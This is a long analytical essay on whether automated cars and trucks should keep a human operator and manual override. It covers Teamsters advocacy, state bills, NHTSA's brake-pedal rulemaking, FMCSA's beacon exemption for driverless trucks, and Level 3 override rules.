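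Updated UN rules for Level 2 systems allow a car to overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation. On motorways, they also let drivers take their hands off the wheel while the system checks that they are looking ahead. The European Transport Safety Council objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that drivers pay less attention as such systems improve. Hands-free driving also delays an override, because a driver whose hands are in their lap has to find the wheel before they can grip and pull it, possibly after the car has begun to change lanes.

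## The case for a trained driver in the seat

A brake pedal that overrides the computer is useless in a truck with nobody aboard to press it. The Teamsters want the law to require a licensed person in every automated vehicle, however good its computer is. Hundreds of thousands of the union's roughly 1.3 million members in the United States, Canada and Puerto Rico drive for a living, so it has a stake in the outcome and doesn't hide it. But most of its arguments are about safety, and some are much stronger reasons to require a driver at the controls than others.

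### From keeping trucks out to keeping drivers in

In September 2017, the union sent its general secretary-treasurer, Ken Hall, to testify as the Senate considered a bill on self-driving vehicles. In *Testimony of Ken Hall* (Hall, 2017), he raised safety, hacking and wages but did not ask for a driver in the seat. He wanted senators to treat heavy trucks separately from cars. In a news release that week, the Teamsters (2017) more bluntly opposed including trucks in the bill at all.

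The demand for a person aboard dates from at least 2021, when it covered small vehicles. The Teamsters had joined the Transportation Trades Department, a coalition of transport unions, in a set of principles for Congress. According to Fleet News Daily's *Teamsters, Transportation Trades Announce Worker-First AV Legislative Framework*, vehicles under 10,000 pounds would need a human driver or operator, and heavier ones would stay outside the legislation. Bloch, testifying for the Teamsters in the House, cited the principles and asked Congress to mandate the "opportunity for human intervention" in commercial vehicles.

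By February 2022 the request clearly covered trucks. Jerry Wood, president of a Teamsters local in Kansas and Missouri, spoke against a Kansas bill on automated vehicles. In *Testimony before the Senate Transportation Committee*, Wood (2022) called the lack of a human operator as a failsafe the bill's foremost problem. In January 2023 the union backed a California bill to require an operator. In September it published its first federal policy framework on automated vehicles, in which the Teamsters (2023) ask Congress to keep a human operator in all of them, whatever their SAE level. That includes Level 5, at which a vehicle by definition can drive itself without a human, so the requirement would remain however much the technology improved.

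Several of the framework's other demands also relate to override. The operator would need a commercial driver's licence and would have to obey the limits on truckers' working hours. Heavy trucks would keep their traditional controls. Companies would have to report each time the operator re-engaged, and publish the data. The union also wants a ban on carrying hazardous materials with no driver aboard. That ban would be redundant if every vehicle had an operator, so it is presumably a fallback in case Congress refuses to require one.

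The Teamsters were still demanding human operators in late 2025, when the head of the driverless truck developer Aurora rejected the demand, according to Axios' *CEO of self-driving truck company rejects Teamsters demand for human operators* (2025). *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (Williams, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a union spokesperson promised to do everything in the union's power to block "dangerous" bills without human operator requirements.

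### Eighty thousand pounds

A loaded American truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, about 20 times as much as a car, and it takes longer to stop. If a car brakes at 7 metres per second squared and a loaded truck at 4.5, the car stops from 65 miles per hour in about 60 metres and the truck in about 94, not counting reaction time. Hall called it reckless to apply rules designed for cars to such vehicles. He also asked how an automated truck would get around a warehouse yard without injuring workers.

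The California Labor Federation makes a better version of the argument, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 316* (2023). It argues that first responders can move a stalled driverless car but can't easily move a truck, and that a truck braking hard on a freeway for no reason could cause a mass-casualty crash. San Francisco officials had already described driverless cars blocking traffic for minutes to hours. City officials reported 92 incidents over seven months to the state's utilities regulator, according to a League of California Cities statement in the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 2286* (2024). Stopping in the lane may be a tolerable minimal risk condition for a small car on a city street, but it is much worse for a tractor-trailer on a freeway, and a driver aboard could at least try to move the truck to the shoulder.

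A heavier truck does more harm in a crash, though, whether a person or a computer made the mistake. According to the committee's figures, 83% of the people killed in large-truck crashes were outside the truck. In 63% of fatal crashes involving large trucks, the critical event was something in the truck's lane or entering it, such as another vehicle or a person. The staff concede that a computer with faster braking could reduce those collisions. So a truck's weight is a good reason to demand more proof before removing the driver, but it doesn't show that the driver makes the truck safer.

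### The car under the trailer

Mike Fry, a San Francisco truck driver with 27 years' experience, told a union rally in 2023 that "you cannot program instinct into a computer" (Beam, 2023, *California explores allowing self-driving semitrucks despite stiff opposition*). He described a car that lost control and became wedged beneath his trailer. He knew not to slam on the brakes, so he moved slowly to the side of the road and drove alongside some bushes, which dislodged the car.

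This is the union's best example. Braking hard is usually the safe response to a collision, but here an experienced driver judged it wrong. He then used the roadside in a way that no engineer is likely to have planned for. "Program" is no longer quite the right word, because developers now train driving software on recorded driving as well as writing rules for it. But few recordings would contain a car stuck under a trailer.

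But Fry was already driving, with his hands on the wheel and a sense of how the truck was moving. A person supervising a computer would have to notice the car, work out what had happened and take control before improvising. Fry's account is also a single story, told at a rally, and nobody has counted how often drivers improvise well and how often they make things worse. Wood fairly pointed out in Kansas that crash statistics leave out the crashes drivers avoid.

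Wood's other evidence is weaker. He cited an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety finding that fully automated vehicles could struggle to prevent two-thirds of crashes. But the crashes in the study happened with people driving, so the study can't show that a driver would have prevented them. The institute expected automated vehicles to avoid the other third because they would have better perception and wouldn't get drunk or fall asleep. It thought they could avoid more if their designers put safety ahead of speed and convenience. Wood also cited the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona, but that car had a safety driver in the seat.

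Jonathan Wood, a South Carolina fleet driver who wrote to Congress in 2026, offers a more useful case. In Overdrive's *Trucker to Congress* (2026), he says the automatic braking on his new Kenworth locked up when there was no threat, and he had to use the pedals to try to cancel it. A person at the controls can catch this kind of failure, which lasts a few seconds and is remedied by a familiar movement of the foot. But he too was already driving, and the fault was in a driver-assistance feature rather than an automated driving system.

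### Hacking

Hall warned in 2017 that a truck driver would have to think about someone hacking the rig and using it as a weapon, as attackers had used vehicles in Nice and Barcelona. The threat comes from connecting a truck's controls to a network, so it exists even with a driver in the truck, as in Hall's example. Removing the driver takes away one possible defence.

The California Labor Federation argued that an operator could take over from hackers, which matters most when the truck is carrying hazardous freight. Whether this would work depends on the hardware. A steering shaft or an independent cut-off button might let the driver regain control, but in a truck with steer-by-wire, an attacker who reached the steering software could make the truck ignore the driver's steering.

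By 2026 the union was concentrating on who builds and guides the vehicles. The Teamsters (2026) endorsed a Senate bill to ban connected vehicles made by China and other foreign adversaries. In June Cole Scandaglia, the union's deputy political director, objected before a Senate subcommittee to Waymo's use of remote workers in the Philippines to guide cars on American streets, and said nobody outside the country should do so (*Testimony of Cole Scandaglia*, 2026). These measures would improve security with or without a person in the cab. Requiring a driver in the seat is a weak substitute, because a driver can respond only after an attack has begun.

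### Fires, flat tyres and breakdowns

Truck drivers do a good deal besides driving. Aaron Issacs, a Teamster with nearly three decades on the road, said in a release from the Teamsters (2023) that he had put out car fires, changed tyres for stranded motorists and pulled people out of the way of highway traffic. Jonathan Wood lists more routine tasks: inspecting equipment, securing the load, talking to police and setting out warning triangles. Hall's question about warehouse yards is also relevant, since there is still work to do after the truck leaves the freeway.

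The committee staff tried to quantify the fires. Truck drivers must carry extinguishers, and vehicle fires in the United States killed 560 civilians in 2018. But that total covers all vehicles, and the staff had no estimate of how many fires truckers put out.

Roadside rescues by truckers may be the union's best argument for requiring a person in the truck by law rather than leaving the choice to companies. A trucking company earns nothing when its driver pulls a stranger out of a burning car, so it has no reason to count the loss of such rescues when deciding whether to remove the driver. But rescues don't justify requiring someone at the controls, because a person in the passenger seat could use a fire extinguisher just as well.

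### Who answers for the truck

A driver gives the police someone to question and the courts someone to hold responsible. In Texas, when an automated driving system is on, the system's owner counts as the operator under traffic law, and the system itself counts as licensed. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* explains that HB 4402, a 2025 bill, would have ended both rules for commercial vehicles. The Teamsters supported HB 4402 and opposed a second bill, which they said would make it harder to hold developers liable for crashes.

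Scandaglia made a broader complaint in 2026. He told senators that the only federal requirement specific to automated vehicles was to report significant crashes, and he rejected any system in which companies certify themselves.

Putting a driver in the seat could also make responsibility less clear. After a crash, a manufacturer could argue that the driver should have caught the computer's mistake, and the driver could be blamed for a machine that someone else designed. The union's framework would partly guard against this by assigning liability to the vehicle or system manufacturer "where appropriate" and barring employers from using recorder data to discipline the operator. But it has no rule for dividing the blame when the computer errs and the operator reacts too late, which is probably the case courts would see most.

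### Pay and hours in an automated cab

Drivers could keep their jobs but earn less. Hall told senators that millions of Americans might see their pay cut because a computer now did half the job. To prevent this, the framework would keep the licence and working-hours rules in force while the computer drives. In most cases, the hours rules allow 11 hours of driving after 10 hours off duty. According to FreightWaves' *Trucking union sets highway bill priorities*, the union later asked Congress to extend the same federal rules to anyone with any level of oversight over an automated vehicle, which would seem to include remote staff.

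One reason to count supervision as work is safety. Otto's test driver found supervising harder than ordinary driving, and a tired supervisor is a poor backup. But the rule would also remove much of the commercial reason for automation. The California committee's staff cite research estimating that labour makes up roughly 40% of trucking costs and predicting that automation will keep trucks moving through drivers' rest breaks. An operator that must fully pay a driver and follow the usual limits on hours saves neither the wages nor the time. Scandaglia argued that cutting labour costs is the main motive for automated vehicles.

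Scandaglia's testimony also contains awkward evidence from the railways, where Teamsters-affiliated engineers already work beside automation. Trip Optimizer, a system similar to cruise control, can control a locomotive's throttle, and some railways require its use for as much as 95% of a trip. When it fails or something unusual happens, the engineer must take over in a difficult situation with little or no warning. Scandaglia feared that long periods of automated operation would erode engineers' skills, and he suggested a legal minimum of manual operation. He added that engineers who override the system beyond a threshold set by management may now face discipline.

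If the computer drives 95% of each trip, a truck driver would lose practice, and one who fears a reprimand might hesitate to take the wheel. None of the state driver-seat bills sets a minimum amount of manual driving or protects a driver who overrides the computer.

### Independent truckers and other unions

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) represents truckers who run their own businesses. They have no employer to bargain with, and driverless fleets would compete with them. Land Line, the association's magazine, reports that OOIDA opposes letting autonomous trucking companies certify their own vehicles. OOIDA also objects to exempting Aurora from a rule that human drivers must follow. Neither objection amounts to a demand for a permanent driver, because a driverless truck that passed an independent test and obeyed the same rules as everyone else would satisfy both.

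Jonathan Wood, who drives for a large fleet, makes a similar argument but wants the driver to stay in the meantime. He spent 21 years in aircraft maintenance and compares self-certification to the oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX. He also notes that airliners still carry two pilots after decades of automation. The airliner comparison better supports having a trained person on board than relying on that person to react in a second or two, because a crew at cruising height usually has more time than a truck driver in traffic.

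Other transport unions are concerned with bus passengers and road crews. The Transportation Trades Department's *Labor Principles for Autonomous Vehicle Legislation* (2021) stresses that commercial operators "do not just drive" and have training for adverse situations. The department's *Statement for the Record* discusses people outside the vehicle, such as those who repair bridges or respond to fires, who depend on vehicles behaving predictably. A driver might help them, but so would a strict federal test of how the computer behaves in a work zone.

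### What the bills would require

Union officials often describe these bills as putting an operator "behind the wheel". Teamsters Joint Council 7's *California Teamsters, Elected Officials Announce Reintroduction of AV Human Operator Bill* described AB 2286 this way. Most of the bills' texts require less than an operator behind the wheel.

| Bill | Vehicles | Licence and training | Where the person must be | What the person must be able to do |
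|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 (2023) and AB 2286 (2024) | 10,001 lb or more | All qualifications for the vehicle type; training in operating it and shutting it off | Physically present in the vehicle | Nothing stated beyond the training |
| Nevada SB 395 (2025) | Over 26,000 lb, and some passenger vehicles | Commercial licence; same training as California | Seated where they can take immediate manual control | Take over at once after a system failure or other emergency |
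| Colorado HB26-1286 (2026), as passed | 26,001 lb or more | Commercial licence with any required endorsements; no extra training | In the cab, and in the driver's seat only with hazardous materials | Monitor the driving and intervene if it becomes illegal or unsafe |
| Massachusetts S.2393 and H.3669 | Any weight | All qualifications; no extra training | Physically present, where they can monitor the vehicle | Intervene, for example by operating it or shutting it off |
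| Texas HB 4402 (2025) | Commercial vehicles, generally 26,001 lb or more | Licence for the vehicle type; no extra training | Physically present in the vehicle | Perform the whole driving task |

Unlike the union's framework, several of these bills would have set temporary requirements. Nevada's would have expired in 2035 and Colorado's in 2031. California's would have let legislators lift the requirement after an official report on safety and jobs. Colorado's governor vetoed the state's bill in May 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026). California's governor had already vetoed both of that state's bills.

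The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2286* (2024) would apparently allow a repeat of Otto's 2016 beer delivery with the only driver resting in the sleeper berth, because that driver is trained, licensed and inside the truck. Older state law, which the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2023) reprints, is stricter. It requires test drivers to sit in the driver's seat, ready to take over immediately. Before deployment, manufacturers must also certify that the operator can take control with the brake, the accelerator or the steering wheel. Existing law therefore already required a working override, and the new bills would have added a person who need not be sitting near the controls.

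The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 4402* (2025) would probably allow the berth too, because it requires the operator to be able to drive but not to watch the road. It would help with the controls, though, by repealing an exemption that frees vehicles designed only for computer driving from state rules on equipment for human drivers.

In Massachusetts the driver would have to leave the berth, because nobody can monitor the road from there. But the Legislature's *An Act relative to the safety of autonomous vehicles* (2025) accepts "operating or shutting off" the vehicle as intervention, so a passenger with a stop button might meet the requirement. The text also has gaps that its sponsors may not have intended. It covers vehicles registered in the state, so it seems to leave out trucks registered elsewhere. A robotaxi driving empty to its next customer carries neither passengers nor goods, so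 it might not need an operator until someone gets in.

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1286* (2026) imposes the strongest duty to pay attention. A person in the truck must monitor it and intervene when necessary, and legislators added the words "prepared to intervene" to the version they first considered. Yet with an ordinary load, that person may sit in the passenger seat. If the truck drifted towards a barrier, they would have to change seats before steering, unless the builder had fitted a second set of controls. A fine of $1,000 for a first offence, doubling with each further one, would not remove that delay.

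Only the Nevada Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 395* (2025) requires the person to stay within reach of the controls whatever the truck is carrying. The Teamsters (2025) could fairly call this "behind the wheel". But the bill doesn't require the driver to watch the road, so the driver could read until an alarm sounded, as in a Level 3 car. Combining Nevada's seat requirement with Colorado's duty to monitor would come closest to what the union describes in its speeches.

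Even that combination would not specify how hard a driver must pull to take control, how quickly the computer must give it up, or whether the computer may ever keep it. Vehicle design is a federal matter, so the union asks in its framework for federal standards on how a vehicle interacts with its operator. It also wants federal law to be a minimum that leaves stricter state rules in force.

Congress has been moving away from what the Teamsters want. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a federal framework for automated trucks that would require an operator aboard only in some cases. In other cases, developers would have to document that the truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The highway bill that Jonathan Wood wrote to Congress about would also extend federal pre-emption to automated trucks, which could displace state laws like those the Teamsters have been seeking.

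## The case for removing the driver and the controls

Companies that want an empty cab argue that a person who watches a computer drive soon stops paying attention. Google saw this happen in the autumn of 2012, when it lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees who had volunteered to use them for the freeway part of their commute. The volunteers promised in writing to pay attention the whole time, and they knew that cameras were filming them. Google's October 2015 report on the project described one who turned round at 65 miles per hour to look in the back seat for a laptop that could charge a phone. People trusted the car as soon as they saw that it worked. Google gave up on the freeway system and set out to build a car that would never need anyone to take over.

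This is an anecdote from a company with a product to sell, and the volunteers were commuters, not professionals paid to supervise. Still, it shaped Google's view of its rivals. IEEE Spectrum's *A Google Car Can Qualify As A Legal Driver* reports that carmakers preferred to add features such as lane keeping one at a time, and that Google called these half-measures dangerous because they might lull people into a false sense of security. Google wanted to remove the wheel and pedals and leave only an on-off switch.

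### Google's letter and NHTSA's answer

American carmakers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, which assumed that every car had a driver. In November 2015 Chris Urmson, who then ran Google's car project and now heads Aurora, asked NHTSA how the standards applied to a car without a driver. The brake standard was the main obstacle, because it required a foot control to activate the brakes.

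Google (2015) argued in a letter that a working pedal would make the car less safe, because anyone who pressed it, deliberately or by accident, would interfere with the computer that was already driving. The letter made the same argument about the steering wheel, the indicator stalk and the headlamp switch.

Google also pointed out that NHTSA wrote in 2001 that it had adopted the pedal rule to harmonise standards rather than for any engineering reason. But NHTSA made that remark while easing the rules for people who modify cars, for example so that a disabled driver can brake by hand. The remark is a good argument against requiring a foot-operated brake, but it does little to justify giving occupants no brake at all.

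The safety argument depends on the computer being right when it and a passenger disagree. Google cited more than a million miles of automated driving without a crash caused by a system failure. For much of that distance, staff sat in modified production cars and could take over, so the record reflects the performance of both the computer and its safety drivers. The distance is also short compared with the roughly 100 million miles Americans drive for each road death. The letter also stated that a Level 4 car would brake appropriately "by definition", but the definition describes what the designers intend, and a car can fall short of it.

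In February 2016, NHTSA (2016) agreed with Google that the computer was the driver of its self-driving car. Federal rules defined the driver as the occupant immediately behind the steering control, but nobody in Google's car would fit that description, so the agency interpreted the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". It also confirmed that no federal standard expressly required a steering wheel.

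That did not remove the need for a brake pedal. The standard required a foot control, so a car braked only by computer did not comply. Google said its car would stop just as well, but NHTSA could not change the rule's plain wording through interpretation. It would have to propose a change and take comments, and in the meantime Google could apply for an exemption. The agency gave the same answer about the headlamp switch and the manual control for cancelling a turn signal. It reported Google's concern that controls could be "detrimental to safety" without endorsing it.

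In the same answer, NHTSA accepted that the computer could count as the driver who must be able to operate the controls, but said that it could not treat the car as compliant until it had a way to test this. NHTSA (2020) later criticised that reasoning because it had in effect required manufacturers to design cars around each step of the agency's test procedures.

### NHTSA's 2026 proposals

NHTSA started the brake rulemaking ten years after the letter. In June 2026 it proposed to drop the hand and foot brake controls from vehicles that only a computer can drive, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. Vehicles that a person can also drive would keep them. By then Google's argument had become conventional. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026),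 a law firm's summary, describes a pedal within a passenger's reach as a possible hazard.

The required stopping distance would stay the same. For a car without a brake pedal, testers would measure it from when the computer sends the electronic brake command instead of when a foot presses the pedal. Onboard equipment would have to apply the brakes, so a car could not depend on a command from outside. Commercial Carrier Journal reports that NHTSA confirmed that no federal standard requires an accelerator pedal.

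These tests would show that a car stops when its computer signals it to, but not that the computer sends the signal when a child runs into the road. NHTSA acknowledged this gap, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), and says it is developing separate standards for how well the computer drives. On the same day, it withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme in which companies would have reported more about their vehicles in return for possible exemptions. NHTSA expected few to join. Google's case for removing the pedal depends on how well the computer drives, and the pedal may be removed before any federal standard for that exists.

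The October 2026 proposal deals with the lighting controls from the 2016 letter. Vehicles that only a computer drives would no longer need manual switches for turn signals, hazard lights and headlamp beams, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*. The proposal would also set standards for cyan marker lamps, which manufacturers could fit to show that the computer is driving. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* describes lamps visible from the front, sides and rear, at least 15 inches above the ground and no brighter than the parking lights. Maxim Vovenko, a member of the public, objected that drivers who recognise a driverless car may cut in front of it because they expect it to yield. That seems plausible, and it would be a drawback of marking the cars.

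A company can remove the driver without removing the controls. A company that leaves out the pedals must currently seek an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Waymo needs no exemption because it uses modified production cars with steering wheels and pedals. The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles* reports that Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten US cities.

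A carmaker could also keep the wheel and pedals but disconnect them during automated trips, as the mechanical lock in Calspan's 1995 study would have done. That would prevent the accidental braking that worried Google and still let a mechanic move the car. The remaining reasons to leave the controls out are cost, cabin space and the freedom to face the seats in any direction, which are reasonable commercial motives but not safety arguments.

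### What takes the driver's place

A truck driver with a mechanical fault steers to the shoulder, stops, warns other traffic and calls for help. In a driverless vehicle, several machines and people share this work. Whether they can cope depends on how the computer fails. It may shut down, for example because it loses power, or it may keep running but misread the road, for example by misclassifying a person as a shadow.

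Duplicate equipment protects against a computer that stops working. In a typical design, the main computer sends a signal to a backup many times a second. If the signals stop, the backup takes over and brings the vehicle to a halt along a path that the main computer has already planned. The steering has two motors, or one motor with two sets of windings, and each half has its own controller and power supply. A second braking system works if the first one fails. Waymo describes duplicates of this kind in its safety reports. If the backup needed a tenth of a second to detect that the signals had stopped, a truck at 65 miles per hour would travel about ten feet in that time. No driver could take over that quickly, so the developers have the stronger argument about this kind of failure.

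A backup that activates only when the main computer stops sending signals doesn't help if that computer is still running but making errors. Waymo therefore adds a separate collision-avoidance system that monitors the road and can brake by itself. This system helps when it detects something the main computer has missed, but if heavy spray obscures the sensors of both, they can make the same error.

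The vehicle then has to reach its minimal risk condition, the stopped state that replaces a human takeover. How safe that is depends on what still works. A truck with all its sensors can look for a wide shoulder or the next exit, but one that has lost its view to one side may have to stop in its lane. The manoeuvre can also do harm if the software misclassifies the situation. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, but its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet, when almost any driver who had seen her fall would have stayed put.

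Remote assistance lets a person advise the car's computer. When a Waymo car cannot tell, for instance, which lanes a row of cones has closed, it sends a question and camera images to a staff member, who picks an answer or suggests a path. The computer on board decides whether the suggestion is safe to follow and does the steering and braking. The assistant cannot take over the steering to avoid a crash. Remote driving, in which a person steers over a video link, is limited by delay. If the video and the reply took a quarter of a second in total, a vehicle at 65 miles per hour would travel 24 feet before it responded.

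If the main computer fails, a remote assistant can no longer advise the car and can only talk to the passengers and send a recovery crew. The backup has to stop the car. There may also be too few remote staff to handle every request. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars met dark traffic lights all over the city, and many sent requests for confirmation at once. Staff could not answer them quickly enough, and stationary cars added to the congestion. Human drivers would have made plenty of mistakes at those junctions, but they would not all have had to wait for the same remote staff.

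Passengers in a robotaxi usually have a button for telling the car to pull over. As with Calspan's panic button, the passenger chooses to stop and the computer chooses where. The button does nothing if it relies on a main computer that has failed. Engineers could wire it to the backup or directly to the brakes, as DARPA's emergency stop could halt a racing robot by radio. But then a child who pressed it might stop the car in a fast lane. In a footnote to the June proposal, NHTSA took no position on how a passenger should be able to order a stop or how the car should respond. For now, the agency will deal with bad designs through its power over safety defects.

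Some companies put an employee in the car but not in the driver's seat. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, a monitor rode in the front passenger seat. A monitor there can notice a computer error that a backup computer may miss and order a stop, but cannot steer round an obstacle without reaching across the car. If the main computer stops working, the backup will probably start braking before the monitor reacts. The monitor is mainly useful for catching misjudgements that develop over several seconds, such as a slow turn into the wrong lane.

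Police and firefighters need to know whether a computer is driving, reach someone who can answer for the vehicle, and get it out of the way. The cyan lamps would help with the first task. For the second, a California law passed in 2024 requires companies, from July 2026, to run a phone line for emergency services and to fit driverless vehicles with a two-way voice link. The steering wheel still matters for the third. If the computer has failed, a firefighter can drive a car with ordinary controls once the company or the car releases them. A car without those controls has to wait for a tow truck or for people strong enough to push it.

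### Triangles and beacons

When a truck breaks down on the highway, federal rules give the driver ten minutes to set out three devices, usually reflective triangles, to warn other traffic. On an ordinary road, one goes about ten feet from the truck, one about 100 feet behind it and one about 100 feet ahead. A driverless truck has nobody aboard to do this, so the rule was an obstacle for developers who wanted to run their trucks on highways.

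Aurora and Waymo asked in 2023 to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate trucking, refused in December 2024. According to FMCSA, the companies wanted the exemption for themselves and for "other similarly situated companies", using beacons of "any configuration of similar effectiveness". The agency objected that this covered "unspecified carriers using unspecified equipment on unspecified vehicles", and it found that the plan included too little monitoring. It did not rule out beacons in principle.

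Aurora sued, then dropped the case after it received a temporary waiver in October 2025. FMCSA's *Cover Letter to Aurora Operations Inc* (2026) explains that a later version of the waiver addressed the earlier objections by keeping the trucks mainly on interstate highways and requiring any other company to notify the agency and certify that it met the conditions.

The five-year exemption took effect on 7 October 2026 and is open to other companies on similar terms. *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (2026) lists its conditions. Amber beacons must be visible from the front and rear and start flashing within five minutes of a stop, and the normal hazard lights must stay on. Companies must report within five days any crash that happens while the beacons are required, and file annual reports. According to Infobae's *Estados Unidos autorizó a los camiones sin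 conductor a prescindir de los* (2026), the beacons also need a backup power source.

FMCSA relied partly on studies of how motorists behave. Drivers who saw the beacons began to brake or change lanes farther from the stopped truck than drivers who saw triangles, and at night they passed it more slowly. This evidence is useful because the triangles are meant to make approaching drivers react. The agency also cited Aurora's record under the waiver. From October 2025 to January 2026, 34 trucks covered more than 500,000 miles without a beacon failure or a crash while the beacons were on. However, a beacon matters only while the truck is stopped, and the beacons flashed for less than ten hours in all, which is too short to reveal a rare failure.

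OOIDA, the independent truckers' association, asked what would happen if the truck lay on its side or the lights failed. FMCSA replied that warning triangles fall over too, and that drivers sometimes place them badly or are too badly hurt to place them at all. Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026) quotes the agency's conclusion that it had "no data" suggesting that beacons fail more often than triangles. That is a fair reply to a demand for perfection, but after ten hours of use the agency had little data either way.

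OOIDA's older objection about curves is harder to answer. When a truck stops just past a bend or the crest of a hill, federal rules require the driver to place a warning device up to 500 feet back, where approaching traffic can see it. At 65 miles per hour, that distance gives about five seconds' warning, which a beacon mounted on the hidden truck cannot provide. Interstates have gentler curves than other roads, so the waiver's limit reduced the problem, but a driver with a triangle can handle the remaining cases better than a beacon can.

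Developers respond that someone has to walk along the highway to place warning triangles. Gerardo Interiano, who handles Aurora's government relations, said that the beacons warn traffic at once without putting a person at risk. A beacon that starts within five minutes can also warn traffic while a driver might still be looking for the triangles.

### Aurora's empty trucks

Urmson makes a similar argument about the whole job. Asked about the Teamsters' demand, he told Axios that trucking is "a very dangerous job" with many health problems and a poor quality of life. He wants drivers to move into dispatch and running freight terminals. By the California committee's figures, about one in six people killed in large-truck crashes is inside the truck. Most of those occupants' deaths would be avoided even if driverless trucks crashed as often as human-driven ones, because the cab would be empty.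 People in other vehicles would be safer only if driverless trucks crashed less often or less severely, which has to be judged from crash records.

A driverless truck can also run for longer, because the limits on drivers' working hours do not apply to it. In February 2026 Aurora (2026) announced that it had validated driverless runs on the 1,000-mile route between Fort Worth and Phoenix, and said that eliminating rest breaks could cut transit times nearly in half. At a steady 60 miles per hour, the trip takes about 17 hours, and a lone driver's ten-hour rest stretches it to about 27. The time saved is therefore closer to 40%, which is still a lot for a trucking company with thin margins.

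Aurora began driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in April 2025, either with nobody aboard or with a person in the back. Within three weeks it put an observer in the driver's seat. Land Line's *Aurora says DOT has approved its warning device exemption* (2025) reports that Paccar, which made the trucks, had asked for this. Urmson wrote at the time that Paccar was concerned about prototype parts in its truck, and that Aurora did not think the observer was necessary for safety. The observer was not there to drive, so the episode provides little evidence about whether a supervising driver prevents crashes. It is still awkward for Aurora that the truck's manufacturer wanted somebody in the seat.

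By October 2025 Aurora had five driverless trucks regularly carrying freight, according to Land Line's *Driverless trucks surpass 100,000 miles in Texas* (2025). FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* describes the company's plan to run without the observer, using a new fleet based on trucks from another manufacturer, International. Weather limited Aurora more than the observer did. Aurora says bad weather constrained its driverless runs in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025, and that software it released in early 2026 can handle rain, fog and heavy wind.

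Aurora said it had 109 driverless trucks when it applied for the beacon exemption in April 2026, compared with the 34 that used the waiver up to January. The number that run with nobody aboard is probably lower, because Aurora called its trucks driverless in 2025 while observers were riding in them. In the company's third-quarter report on 28 October 2026, Urmson said that Aurora was hauling freight for major carriers with nobody behind the wheel. The company expected to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year and had more than 20 ready to join the fleet, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*.

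Aurora forecasts 30,000 trucks in 2030. Its competitor Kodiak is further behind in running trucks with empty cabs. Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027* (2026) reports that Kodiak delivered more than 1,300 loads for IKEA over four years with a safety observer aboard, and that in October 2026 the company said it was months away from making such deliveries with no one in the cab.

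## The case for a computer that drives and a person who can always override it

A freight company can do without a driver because nobody needs to ride with the load. A car's owner is usually going along anyway and has less reason to give up the controls. Many lawmakers and carmakers therefore settled on a position between the Teamsters, who would make someone watch the road, and Google, which would have removed the wheel. The computer may do all the driving while the person looks away from the road, but the person keeps a wheel, pedals and the right to take control. Level 3 cars come closest to this arrangement.

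### Reasons to keep the override

The simplest reason for an override is that the car is the owner's property. A child in the back may be choking, or the owner may want to get away from someone threatening them at a junction. An override is useful in such cases even if the computer is the better driver, because the owner has information the computer lacks. But the owner could meet most of these needs by giving a command, such as "stop here" or "take the next exit", through a button or a microphone. The steering wheel matters in the rarer cases where the software rejects the command or wasn't designed to handle it.

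Ownership also gives some people a stronger claim to control the vehicle than others. A robotaxi passenger doesn't own the car. A hired truck driver may be at the wheel but under the authority of the fleet's managers, as on the railways, where managers may discipline engineers who override Trip Optimizer too often.

A person should also be able to override the computer because it can't signal a fault it hasn't detected. If it fails to detect another car, it keeps driving, and only a person can correct it. Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* describes this happening when the Mercedes tried to change lanes into the path of a fast-approaching vehicle. The reviewer grabbed the wheel, and the steering didn't resist.

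That was a Level 2 system, though, and the reviewer was watching the road. Someone reading a message in a Level 3 car would probably have missed the other vehicle too. An override still helps that person when weaving, harsh braking or other drivers' horns alert them to a fault. It helps much less when a mistake gives no such warning, so letting people look away removes a good part of the benefit.

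The override also keeps someone accountable, because a person switched the computer on and could have switched it off. But that person doesn't have to be in the car, and Nevada's first rules allowed for this.

### Nevada and California in 2012

Nevada passed the first American law on self-driving cars in June 2011, and its detailed rules took effect the following March. The Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles' *Adopted Regulation R084-11* (2012) required each test car to carry two trained people, both watching for faults, with one seated within reach of the steering, throttle and brakes.

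Cars on sale needed a certificate from the manufacturer or a licensed testing facility stating whether the operator had to be aboard. If so, the operator had to be able to take control with the brake, accelerator and steering wheel. If not, the car had to be able to move out of traffic and stop by itself after a failure. Whoever switched the computer on counted as the driver under traffic law, even if they were not in the car. Drivers also needed a licence endorsement and had to acknowledge on the application that traffic law still applied to them.

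Nevada thus required an override only where it required a person. Its current statute is similar, in that only vehicles that are not fully autonomous need an accessible off control and a way to alert the operator to take over (Public.Law, *NRS 482A.080*).

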